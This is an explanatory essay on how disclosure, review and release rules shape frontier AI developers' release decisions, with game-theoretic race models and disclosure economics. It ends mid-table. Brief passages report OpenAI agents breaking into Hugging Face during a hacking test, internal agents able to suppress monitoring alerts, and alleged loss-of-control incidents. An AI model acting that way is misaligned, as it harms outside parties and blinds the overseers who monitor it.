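# Disclosure, review and release rules among competing AI developers

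## The decision to release an AI model, and the rules that act on it

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. Few companies build them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two that do. Releasing a model means giving people outside the developer access to it. The developer may give access to a few users, sell it to customers, or let people download the model's weights, which are the files of numbers that make up a trained model. A company gains by releasing a model before its rivals release theirs, but other people bear much of the risk if the model does harm. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves have therefore written or proposed rules for the decision. Much of the effect of these rules depends on who must be told about a model, who examines it, who can refuse its release, when each step must happen, and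 who pays.

### From training to general release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment (use inside the company) and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is an example of how this works.

Before a model is finished, managers decide when to start a training run and whether to let it continue. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, and must pay that money however its business performs, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, a news report on the company's share prospectus. Pausing training is expensive when the developer must pay for the hardware anyway. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* nevertheless proposes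 requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model practises tasks and receives scores.

Next the developer's staff test what the model can do and compare the results with the company's safety framework, its published rules, which set the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches a Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. In August 2026 OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and on 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra was. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a suitably equipped Astra can discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how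 to exploit them, without a human directing every stage.

Everyone with a formal say in that judgement worked for OpenAI or sat on its board. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the top leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Advisers may have to answer for a danger they miss, but a warning that delays a launch costs their company sales. Executives answer to investors for those sales. Board members can give more weight to the long term, though they depend on the staff for most of their information.

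The thresholds also leave room for interpretation. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross its second threshold for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what score would have been high enough to cross it. He rejected Anthropic's finding that the model stayed below a threshold for speeding up AI research. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly three. However, METR's estimate concerned a different internal model of similar ability.

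A developer gains that acceleration from internal use, when its own researchers work with a model. Outsiders can be harmed even at this stage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The break-in did not depend on a decision to release them. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that using AI to speed up research may advance capabilities faster than the company can build safeguards, according to the news report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

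A developer can also stage access, releasing a model first to selected users and later to others. OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and announced that paying ChatGPT users would get a version within days that refuses advanced requests for help with hacking. Anthropic instead varies the safeguards. Mowshowitz explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. Early access may let the selected users repair their own systems before attackers have the same tool. The developer learns from their use but gives up the rest of the market for a while.

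At general release, the leadership collects most of the commercial reward, and much of the decision becomes hard to undo. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), an early paper on the subject, gives two reasons: a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once people have it, and capabilities spread. Nobody can recall downloaded weights. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but doing so disrupts every customer who relies on it.

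Executives answer to the people who can remove them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of financially disinterested members that generally elects a majority of the board, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. The company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the same document that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so people with a stake in the company keep final control even under this unusual structure.

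### Why the developer's interest and the public's differ

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides. A household that burns damp wood saves on fuel, but its neighbours breathe the smoke. The break-in at Hugging Face was also an externality, because Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run the test. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The possible harms are much larger. Anthropic itself warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

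The externality changes the developer's choice. Suppose that another month of testing would reduce the expected harm from a model by *H*, that the developer would bear a share *s* of that harm, and that the month would cost the developer *L* in lost business. A developer that counts only its own money waits if *sH* > *L*. The public gains from waiting if *H* > *C*, where *C* is the cost of delay to everyone, including users who go without the model. *L* includes business that moves to a rival, but *C* does not.

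In an invented example, *H* is $100 million, *s* is one tenth, *L* is $30 million and *C* is $40 million. Waiting saves the developer $10 million but costs it $30 million, so it releases, although waiting would have left everyone together $60 million better off. If *H* were only $20 million, waiting would be a net loss for the public too. A rule can act on this decision in several ways. Liability for damage raises *s*, a rule that makes rivals wait as well lowers *L*, and a power to refuse release takes the decision away from the developer.

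For frontier developers, *L* is large. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic held back its first Mythos model for four months in 2026. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, estimated that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*.

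A developer's loss from waiting depends on what its rivals do, so the problem calls for game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Its central concept is equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own. When the front rows at a concert stand up, everyone behind them stands too. They would all see just as well if everyone sat, but nobody gains by sitting down alone. Similarly, developers can keep their testing short even if each would prefer that all of them tested for longer. The next section uses race models to show when this happens.

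The developer also has private information, which is knowledge relevant to a decision that the other parties lack. It knows which tests it ran, which it left out and how ready the model was. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches objected that no outsider had ever seen the original date. In the same post, it acknowledged that Anthropic's prospectus had told investors of a delay. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches took this as a reason to believe that something in the schedule had changed.

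Legal risk helps here because it turns a statement into a commitment, meaning a promise that carries a penalty if broken or can't be broken at all. For example, a saver who distrusts her own habits can put money in an account that stays locked until December. A safety framework that its author can rewrite at any time is a much weaker commitment, and so is a chief executive's word.

Some private incentives favour care. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in that practice. He also calls the opposite pressure, a commercial race to the bottom, "very real". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but considers Anthropic's own standard, the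 "top" of this race, woefully inadequate. The mechanism is also limited because recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, and much of the testing before a release happens out of sight.

### Disclosure, review and release rules

A disclosure rule governs what a developer must tell, to whom and when. The main American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the act will matter well beyond the state. To meet Californian and European requirements, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains that the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A disclosure rule makes developers share private information but leaves the decision to release a model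 with them.

A review rule sets out who examines a model, what evidence they use and who pays. A review can uncover facts that the developer would not volunteer or has not noticed. A release rule sets out what must be true, or who must agree, before a model is released. OpenAI has imposed one on itself in its framework, which bans releasing High-capability models without adequate safeguards. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes Amodei's proposal for a legal release rule, which would let government agencies or authorised third parties block a model that poses unacceptable risk. A law can combine disclosure, review and release rules, but a duty to submit to review does not by itself give the reviewer power to block a release.

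### The choices that make up a procedure

Two rules with the same purpose can have opposite effects because their details differ. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) critiques the voluntary pre-release review that the US government introduced in 2026. She asks what makes a model subject to review, how long review can last, who gets access, how a developer can appeal and what the public will learn. These questions also apply to private procedures.

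Several laws and bills cover models based on the amount of computation used in training. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in California's earlier bill SB 1047 and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. A developer can know how much computation a model will use before training begins. But it can also plan a model to fall just below the threshold, or add dangerous abilities afterwards through further training that uses little computation, so De Mooy would use the threshold only as a first screen.

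A disclosure rule must also specify who receives the information. A confidential report to a government can include details that would help attackers if published, but customers and independent researchers don't see it. If disclosure is voluntary, the developer decides whom to tell. In September 2026, Kelly described reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

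The choice of reviewer raises the same difficulty. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations it chose itself: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors are credible and their access is real, but OpenAI set the limits on it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four could read the staff's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

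Who pays the reviewer matters for a similar reason. A reviewer that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to soften unwelcome findings. Public funding removes that dependence, but taxpayers then pay for the review. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict-of-interest disclosure, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution. These reduce the problem but do not change who picks the reviewer.

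The largest choice about evidence is who carries the burden of proof. Gaps in knowledge count against release if the developer must show that the risk is acceptable, but in favour of release if a reviewer must prove danger. OpenAI says it is still building towards safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable. Evidence can also come from a different version of the model than the one released. METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

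The American review can last up to thirty days, but De Mooy found no settled answer on when that period starts or what happens when it ends. If the reviewer's silence counts as permission, the reviewer must act in time or lose the chance to object, and a developer may gain by supplying little information and supplying it late. If silence counts as refusal, the reviewer can block a model by doing nothing, and the developer has a strong reason to answer questions quickly. De Mooy prefers a fixed time limit, after which the developer can release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives written reasons that the developer can appeal.

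Others can check the result of a review only if it is published. De Mooy would let a government keep technical findings secret, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, provides for two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

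Finally, a release procedure needs to cover the case in which a rival releases first. A competitor clause is a term in a safety framework that lets a developer relax a requirement because a rival has not met it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise. Such a clause protects a careful company from losing its market to a careless one for no gain in safety, but it also makes each company's caution depend on its least cautious rival.

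The views that follow disagree about who should make these choices. Supporters of compulsory publication would require developers to disclose what they know and let customers, courts and critics respond. Supporters of public review want a government body that can refuse a release. Defenders of company discretion would let each developer write and apply its own rules. Others would have a public authority license and oversee private verifiers, which are outside bodies that check a developer's models or safeguards. Advocates of joint industry rules want competitors to commit to the same rules, so that none loses by waiting. Still others distrust all five approaches because they suspect that any rule established companies help write will end up protecting those companies from new competitors.

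## Why competing developers release too early

A developer that keeps working on a model gets a better product, but a rival may take the market in the meantime. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) analyses the choice of when to release as a game between two developers. Qi's developers choose only a release date, whereas the teams in an older race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman choose how much safety to give up. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Qi calls it preliminary and incomplete. Its central result holds when the equations are checked, but several of its policy claims do not.

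### A race between two developers

In Qi's game, the quality *q* of a model rises with the time *t* spent developing it, quickly at first and then more slowly. The harm from releasing it, *h*(*q*), falls as quality rises, and a perfect model does no harm. The first developer to release gets a share *α* of the market, more than half, and the second gets the rest. If both release at the same time, they split it equally. Money earned later is worth less, at a discount rate *r*, so a developer that releases at time *t* earns e^(−*rt*) × *q*(*t*) × its market share.

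Suppose that quality is *q* = 1 − e^(−*γt*), where *γ* sets the speed of improvement, and that *γ* = 0.5, *r* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.6. Quality rises from 0 towards 1, and each unit of delay reduces earnings by about a tenth. A developer without rivals waits as long as quality grows by more than 10% per unit of time. Growth slows to that rate at *t* = (1/*γ*) ln((*γ* + *r*)/*r*), or about 3.58, when quality is 0.83.

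With two developers, the payoffs depend on when the first one releases. The second can always wait until time 3.58, because after losing the race it no longer has a competitor to beat.

| Date of first release | Quality of first model | Leader earns | Follower earns by waiting until 3.58 | Each earns if both release at the first date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.126 | 0.233 | 0.105 |
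| 1.14 | 0.44 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.194 |
| 2.50 | 0.71 | 0.333 | 0.233 | 0.278 |
| 3.58 | 0.83 | 0.349 | 0.233 | 0.291 |

If both planned to release at 3.58, each would expect 0.291. But either could release a moment earlier, take 60% of the market and earn 0.349. Its rival would then do better by moving earlier still. Economists call this preemption, which means acting early in order to act before a rival. The undercutting stops at about 1.14, where the first model is so poor that leading earns no more than following. In symbols, Qi's condition for this date *t*\* is

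*α* e^(−*rt*\*) *q*(*t*\*) = (1 − *α*) e^(−*rT*) *q*(*T*),

where *T* is the lone developer's date of 3.58. A larger prize for being first makes the race worse. If the leader took 80% of the market, it would release at about 0.33, with a quality of only 0.15.

Qi adapted the condition from *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985), which found that the threat of preemption makes two competing firms earn the same. It also found that both firms can settle on a late date if the gain from moving first is small enough. The developers in Qi's model can't do this, because a lead of even one second wins the full extra share. They would have less reason to undercut each other's release dates if a short lead were worth little, which seems likely for software that customers can compare a week later.

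Qi compares these dates with the choice of a planner who cares about everyone. The planner values each of the two releases at e^(−*rt*) × (*q*/2 − *λh*(*q*)), where *λ* is the weight on harm. If harm *h*(*q*) is (1 − *q*)² and *λ* is 1, the planner would release both models at about 4.30, with a quality of 0.88. The lone developer releases earlier because it ignores harm to others, and the leader in a race releases much earlier.

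Most of the loss in this example comes from the race. The planner's dates give society a total net benefit of 0.557. Two developers that ignored the harm but both waited until 3.58 would give 0.544. When they race, one releases at 1.14 and the other at 3.58, and the total is only 0.181. If harm counted ten times as much, the planner's date would move to about 5.8, but racing would still cause around nine tenths of the loss.

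### Whether the second developer also rushes

The payoffs in the table contradict Qi's statement that both developers release at the early date. If both release at 1.14, each earns 0.194, but either could earn 0.233 by waiting until 3.58. Qi's first lemma also rules out a joint release at any date before 3.58, since each developer would gain by releasing a moment sooner. The outcome that fits the condition is one early release and one late one, and the model does not determine which developer goes first.

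The size of the problem depends on whether both models are released early. If both are released at 1.14, the total for society is −0.181, so people would be better off with no release at all. If one is released at 1.14 and the other at 3.58, the total is +0.181. Qi's main conclusion holds in either case, because both times are earlier than 4.30.

OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic all released frontier models between 12 and 24 November 2025, and Qi presents this cluster as a striking confirmation of the model. In a game where the loser of the race takes its time, however, releases should be spread out. The cluster is evidence that developers respond to each other, but it doesn't show that they do so for the reason Qi gives.

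### What four policies do in the game

Qi ranks minimum quality standards above every other policy. A standard of 0.88 would stop either developer from releasing before 4.30, and by then neither has a reason to wait longer, so both release at the planner's date. Each developer also earns more, 0.287 compared with 0.233 in the race, because the standard prevents the undercutting that reduced their profits.

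Qi claims that weaker standards also help, as long as they exceed the quality of the early model. This can fail when the second developer would otherwise have waited. For example, a standard of 0.55 allows release from about date 1.60. A developer then earns slightly more by matching its rival (0.234) than by following later (0.233), so both release on that date and society's total falls from 0.181 to 0.124. The range of standards that backfire is narrow, and a standard near 0.88 is far outside it. A regulator would still have to measure quality and know what level to require. Qi notes that the European Union has repeatedly been late in writing its technical standards and that developers may release earlier in places with no standard.

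A mandatory delay requires a developer to announce that its model is finished, stop improving it, and wait for a period *Δ* before release. Qi argues that every such delay would do harm, because developers would compensate by announcing completion *Δ* earlier, and their models would come out on the same date as before but with lower quality.

The proof does not support this. The delay pushes back both the leader's and the follower's earnings by *Δ*, which multiplies each side of the condition by e^(−*rΔ*). Qi cancels this factor in the appendix and recovers the original condition, but then concludes that the announcement moves forward by *Δ*, which does not follow. The leader still announces at 1.14 with a quality of 0.44, the follower still announces at 3.58, and both models come out *Δ* later.

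A delay in this game therefore only postpones everything, which multiplies society's total by e^(−*rΔ*). A delay of one unit lowers a total of +0.181 to +0.164, because people wait longer for a net benefit. If both developers had released early, the same delay would raise the total from −0.181 to −0.163, because the net harm would arrive later. Short reviews have little effect. If one unit of time were a year, the thirty days that the American pre-release review can last would change the total by less than 1%.

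Qi adds that a delay would raise quality if developers could keep improving the model while they waited, but a short delay still would not. A developer free to choose when to announce would announce *Δ* sooner, work through the waiting period and release on the old date. Only a delay longer than 1.14 would force it to spend more time on development. A waiting period therefore needs some other benefit, such as a reviewer finding a flaw that the developer then has to fix. Qi acknowledges that the benefit of screening out bad models could outweigh the drawbacks of a delay, but the game does not include a reviewer.

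Qi claims that developers can voluntarily agree on a later release date if outsiders can see their promises and punish anyone who breaks them. The proof shows that two developers bound to release at 3.58 earn more (0.291 each) than two that both release early (0.194), but it does not address whether a developer gains by refusing to promise. If its rival is bound to 3.58, an unbound developer can release just before that date and earn 0.349. Penalties for broken promises do not prevent this, because the unbound developer made no promise. A commitment that applies only if the rival makes the same one would solve the problem, and so would a penalty for refusing to commit.

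Qi cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause when safety measures lagged. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that restraint by one developer "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals carried on. In Qi's game, however, it would help. If one developer commits to releasing at time 3.58, the other no longer fears being beaten and waits until just before then, which raises society's total from 0.181 to about 0.544. The committed developer earns 0.233, the same as in the race. This result assumes that a follower keeps 40% of the market however far behind it is. Kaplan's view makes more sense if a long absence costs a company its customers, investors or researchers.

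The fourth policy is a tax equal to the harm a model does. In the example, it would move the leader's release from 1.14 to about 1.88 and raise quality to 0.61. Because the tax doesn't remove the prize for being first, Qi recommends combining it with a standard. Using different numbers, Qi calculates that the tax alone closes 54% of the gap between an unregulated race and the best outcome, again assuming that both developers release early.

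A taxed developer without rivals would choose a date of about 4.02, not the planner's 4.30 as Qi claims. The developer gives the harm of each release less weight because it compares that harm with the whole market, while the planner compares it with half, since two models share the market.

Qi also concludes that more competitors make releases earlier. With three developers and the remaining 40% split between two followers, the leader's date falls to about 0.45. Qi therefore suggests that competition policy may conflict with safety. The calculation assumes that later developers share the rest of the market equally, whatever order they arrive in, so nobody races for second place. Fudenberg and Tirole found that the equal payoffs of the two-firm race do not generally carry over to races with more firms.

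### When nobody knows whether a model is safe

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) drops Qi's assumption that developers know exactly how good and how harmful their models are. The paper models two companies, each with a technology that may be unsafe. Each company can deploy in the first period, which reveals whether its technology is safe, or test privately and decide in the second period whether to deploy. If one company's technology is unsafe, the other's is more likely to be unsafe too, because AI developers use similar methods. A company that deploys first keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters, provided its technology proves safe.

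The race can then depend on what each company expects of the other. Suppose there is a 55% chance that both technologies are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. Testing always reveals which is the case, and a company loses as much from an unsafe deployment as it earns per period from a safe one. The first mover keeps 70% of the market. If one period's profit from the whole market is 1, the formulas of Choi and colleagues give each company 0.225 when both test first and 0.175 when both deploy at once. A company that expects its rival to test does best by testing too, because deploying alone would earn it 0.215. A company that expects its rival to deploy does best by deploying too, because testing first would earn it only 0.135. Both testing and both deploying at once are therefore equilibria, and the companies can end up in the second, which is worse for them, only because each fears being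 left behind. If the first mover kept 75%, each company would deploy at once whatever it expected of the other.

If companies race only because each fears the other won't test, a believable assurance that the rival will may be enough to stop them. It is not enough when the first mover's advantage is large. If the first mover gets a 75% share, a company that trusts its rival to test still gains about 0.01 by deploying first, compared with about 0.06 if it expects the rival to deploy.

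In the model, companies can also release too late. If tests are unreliable and the two technologies are very similar, each company may wait for the other to deploy and reveal whether the technology is safe. Both may then wait even when their joint profits would be higher if one went first. But Choi and colleagues find that competition leads to releases that are too early when the first mover's advantage is large relative to the risk.

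They also show that charging a company for all the harm it causes can make it too cautious, because the company collects only part of the benefit of a safe release and its customers get the rest. If customers gain as much as the company earns, the right liability is half of the total harm. However, the whole analysis assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe technology after one period and prevent further damage, so it does not apply to models whose weights can be downloaded.

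### The most optimistic developer decides

In the models described so far, developers release too early because they want to capture the market. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that parties who care only about the common good can make the same mistake. Suppose any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, and each member estimates the action's value with some error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Since one member is enough, the action is taken whenever the highest estimate is positive, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

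For example, suppose five developers could each release a model with a risky new ability. The release has a true value of −1 for the world, and the developers' estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release to be good. The chance that all five avoid this mistake is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is 58%. With ten developers, it would be 82%.

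The odds depend on the decision rule and on the release's true value. The last column shows the same calculation for a release worth +1.

| Who must favour the release | Chance of release if its value is −1 | Chance of release if its value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | 99.99% |
| One developer chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| At least three of the five | 3% | 97% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% |

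Requiring unanimity almost eliminates bad releases but blocks more than half of the good ones. A veto lets the most pessimistic member decide, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as the same problem in reverse. Majority voting does well at both blocking bad releases and allowing good ones because it follows the middle estimate.

The best rule depends on the stakes. If good and bad releases are equally common and these chances of error stay the same, unanimity beats majority voting only when a bad release does about 18 times as much harm as a good release does good. That condition is hard to meet for an ordinary product but much easier for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

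The parties can also reduce the problem without voting. A developer about to act alone can treat the others' restraint as evidence that its own estimate is too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a party's estimate should be before it acts, assuming that the true values of possible actions are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. To set this threshold, each party must know roughly how many others could act and how much error to expect.

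The 58% figure assumes that the errors are independent. Frontier developers train their models in similar ways and may overlook the same dangers. If they all made the same error, every rule in the table would allow the bad release 16% of the time, and voting would be useless. AI developers' errors are presumably partly correlated, so extra votes would add less information than the table suggests. A vote would also give companies a way to hold back a competitor, an objection that critics of industry-written rules raise.

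Another objection is that the historical record may not favour the principle that Bostrom and colleagues propose. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that they concede this themselves. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought that he should not. They reply that earlier societies may have been too hostile to independent action, in which case the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. This reply is fair, but it makes the case for restraint depend on how strongly people in a given field are already held back. AI companies face strong commercial pressure to release, so this defence of acting alone seems weak in their case.

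### What the models leave out

Qi's most doubtful assumption is that extra development always makes a model safer. Development also makes a model more capable, which can itself be the source of danger. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's most advanced model when the company judged it Critical in cybersecurity, and it would easily have passed a quality standard that measured general ability. If development adds dangerous abilities faster than safeguards, a later release could do more harm than an earlier one. In that case, the argument for a standard holds only if the standard measures safety separately from capability.

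Developers choose how carefully they work as well as how long. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, study teams that can skip precautions to move faster. If careless teams work 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is very large, their formulas imply that the outcome depends on a careless winner's risk of disaster. When that risk is between about 33% and 78%, teams drift towards carelessness even though all would do better with care. Above that range, teams choose care without being pushed. Below it, the group does better when everyone moves fast, and punishing carelessness only slows useful progress. But in this model a careless team that causes a disaster loses its winnings and outsiders are unharmed, so the lower limit is too high for a technology that can harm them.

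Neither Qi nor Bostrom and colleagues distinguish releasing a model from using it internally. A developer that delays a release can keep using the model for its own research, and the public may not know what the model can do. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delay is probably harmful if one counts the risk that a few people gain extreme power. On this view, a planner who counts only the harm from releasing a model will set the release date too late.

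Qi's model also leaves out attackers and defenders. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* models a period in which defenders have a system before attackers do. A longer head start gives defenders more time for repairs, but attackers who expect those repairs hurry to attack before they are made. A model with a single release date can't represent this, because the benefit comes from the gap between the two groups' access. Qi includes a brief extension in which a developer can release narrowly at first and learn about the risks. Developers spend less time on that stage when the first mover's advantage is larger.

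## The case for making developers publish what they know

In Qi's game, a better model earns more money, which assumes that customers can tell how good a model is. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes useful code, but not whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it escaped from a test last month. The developer often knows, and supporters of compulsory publication want the law to make it share that information.

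### What outsiders can do with the information

Under a publication rule, no official has to judge whether a model is safe. Frontier models change from month to month, so a test fixed in a regulation may be out of date before anyone applies it. An official who wrongly blocks a release also keeps a useful model from everyone, whereas a customer who wrongly rejects it leaves others free to buy it.

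Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe how insurers, auditors, corporate buyers and investors could act on published risks. They value an investment in AI as *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*), where *E*(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) is its standard deviation, and *λ* measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Suppose two AI systems would each earn a hospital $10 million a year on average, with standard deviations of $4 million and $12 million. If *λ* is 0.5, the steadier system is worth $8 million to the hospital and the other only $4 million. A hospital that can't tell them apart has no reason to pay more for the steadier one. An insurer that knows the risks can charge a careless developer more before anyone is hurt. Tomei and colleagues concede that insurers still struggle to price these risks, partly because many businesses rely on the same few models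 and could all suffer losses at once.

Courts can use published information too. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its complaint drew on the company's own reports, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In one report, OpenAI had disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general had already responded to news of the Hugging Face break-in by urging Congress to regulate large models, as the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) records. But a company whose reports are quoted in a lawsuit has a reason to write less next time, which is an argument for making publication compulsory.

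Some of the information can be shared privately. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers send plans for training runs only to governments. They would report risks, safeguards, accidents and near misses to governments, to independent experts, and to other developers that report in return. This gives developers a reason to take part, but customers would not receive the information.

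### Why silence should count against a developer

According to an argument economists call unraveling, companies with good news will publish it even if no law requires them to, and their rivals will then have to follow. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, each worked out a version.

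In a simple example, three developers sell models that differ only in safety. A customer who knew how safe each model was would pay $90 for A's, $50 for B's and $40 for C's. Customers know these three values, but not which model has which. Each developer knows its own model's value and can prove it at no cost, and none can lie.

| Who has published | What customers pay a silent developer | Who gains by publishing next |
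|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $60, the average of all three | A, which can get $90 |
| A | $45, the average of B and C | B, which can get $50 |
| A and B | $40 | Nobody, because customers know that the silent developer is C |

A publishes because customers were treating it as average. This lowers the average of the developers that remain silent, which gives B a reason to publish too. Customers then learn everything, even though C publishes nothing. With more developers, the process takes more steps but works the same way.

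People may not be suspicious enough for this to happen. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested a similar game in a laboratory. One player saw a number and chose whether to reveal it, and another guessed the number. When the first player kept quiet, the second tended to guess too high, so players with low numbers gained by hiding them.

### Where the argument breaks down

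Unraveling also stops if publication is expensive. A detailed account of a safeguard may show a rival how to build one, or reveal how a model was trained. Suppose that publishing costs each developer $20 per customer. A still publishes, since it keeps $70 instead of $60. B would keep $30 by publishing and $45 by staying silent, so it stays silent, and customers never learn which of the other two is safer. At a cost of $50, A would stay silent as well.

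The argument works only if customers can check developers' claims. If C could say its model was worth $90 and nobody could prove otherwise, all three developers would say the same and customers would go back to paying $60. An audit or a penalty for false statements could let customers tell the models apart again. A developer can still mislead without lying, for example by reporting results from an easy test.

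Customers must also care about what they learn. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters bears almost none of the harm if the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital. If customers valued safety a tenth as much, the prices in the example would be $9, $5 and $4, and a publication cost of just $5 would keep every developer silent. Tomei and colleagues note that their formula includes only private returns unless someone adds the harm to others. Buyers will therefore respond more strongly to a model that leaks their own data than to one that endangers the public. For public harm, the case for publication depends on courts, legislators and staff.

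The last problem arises when a developer may not have run the test. Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of having tested its model, and can't prove that it hasn't. Customers then can't tell whether a silent developer got a bad result or has no result. With the same three values equally likely, they would pay a silent developer $54. A developer that tested and found a value of $50 therefore does better by staying silent.

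Requiring developers to publish every test result stops them from hiding bad ones, but it can also remove their reason to test. In the example, when publication is voluntary, a developer that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one, which earns it $66 on average, compared with $54 if it doesn't test. If the law makes it publish every result, testing earns it $60 on average. A developer that customers know hasn't tested also earns $60, so it has no reason to pay for a test unless testing helps it find and fix flaws. A publication law therefore works better if it also specifies what developers must test.

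### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, in the form set by the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*. The two laws share most of their wording. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they set danger thresholds, test against them, use outside assessors and manage risks from internal use.

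| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Public report on a new or substantially changed model | Before release or at the same time | Before release or at the same time |
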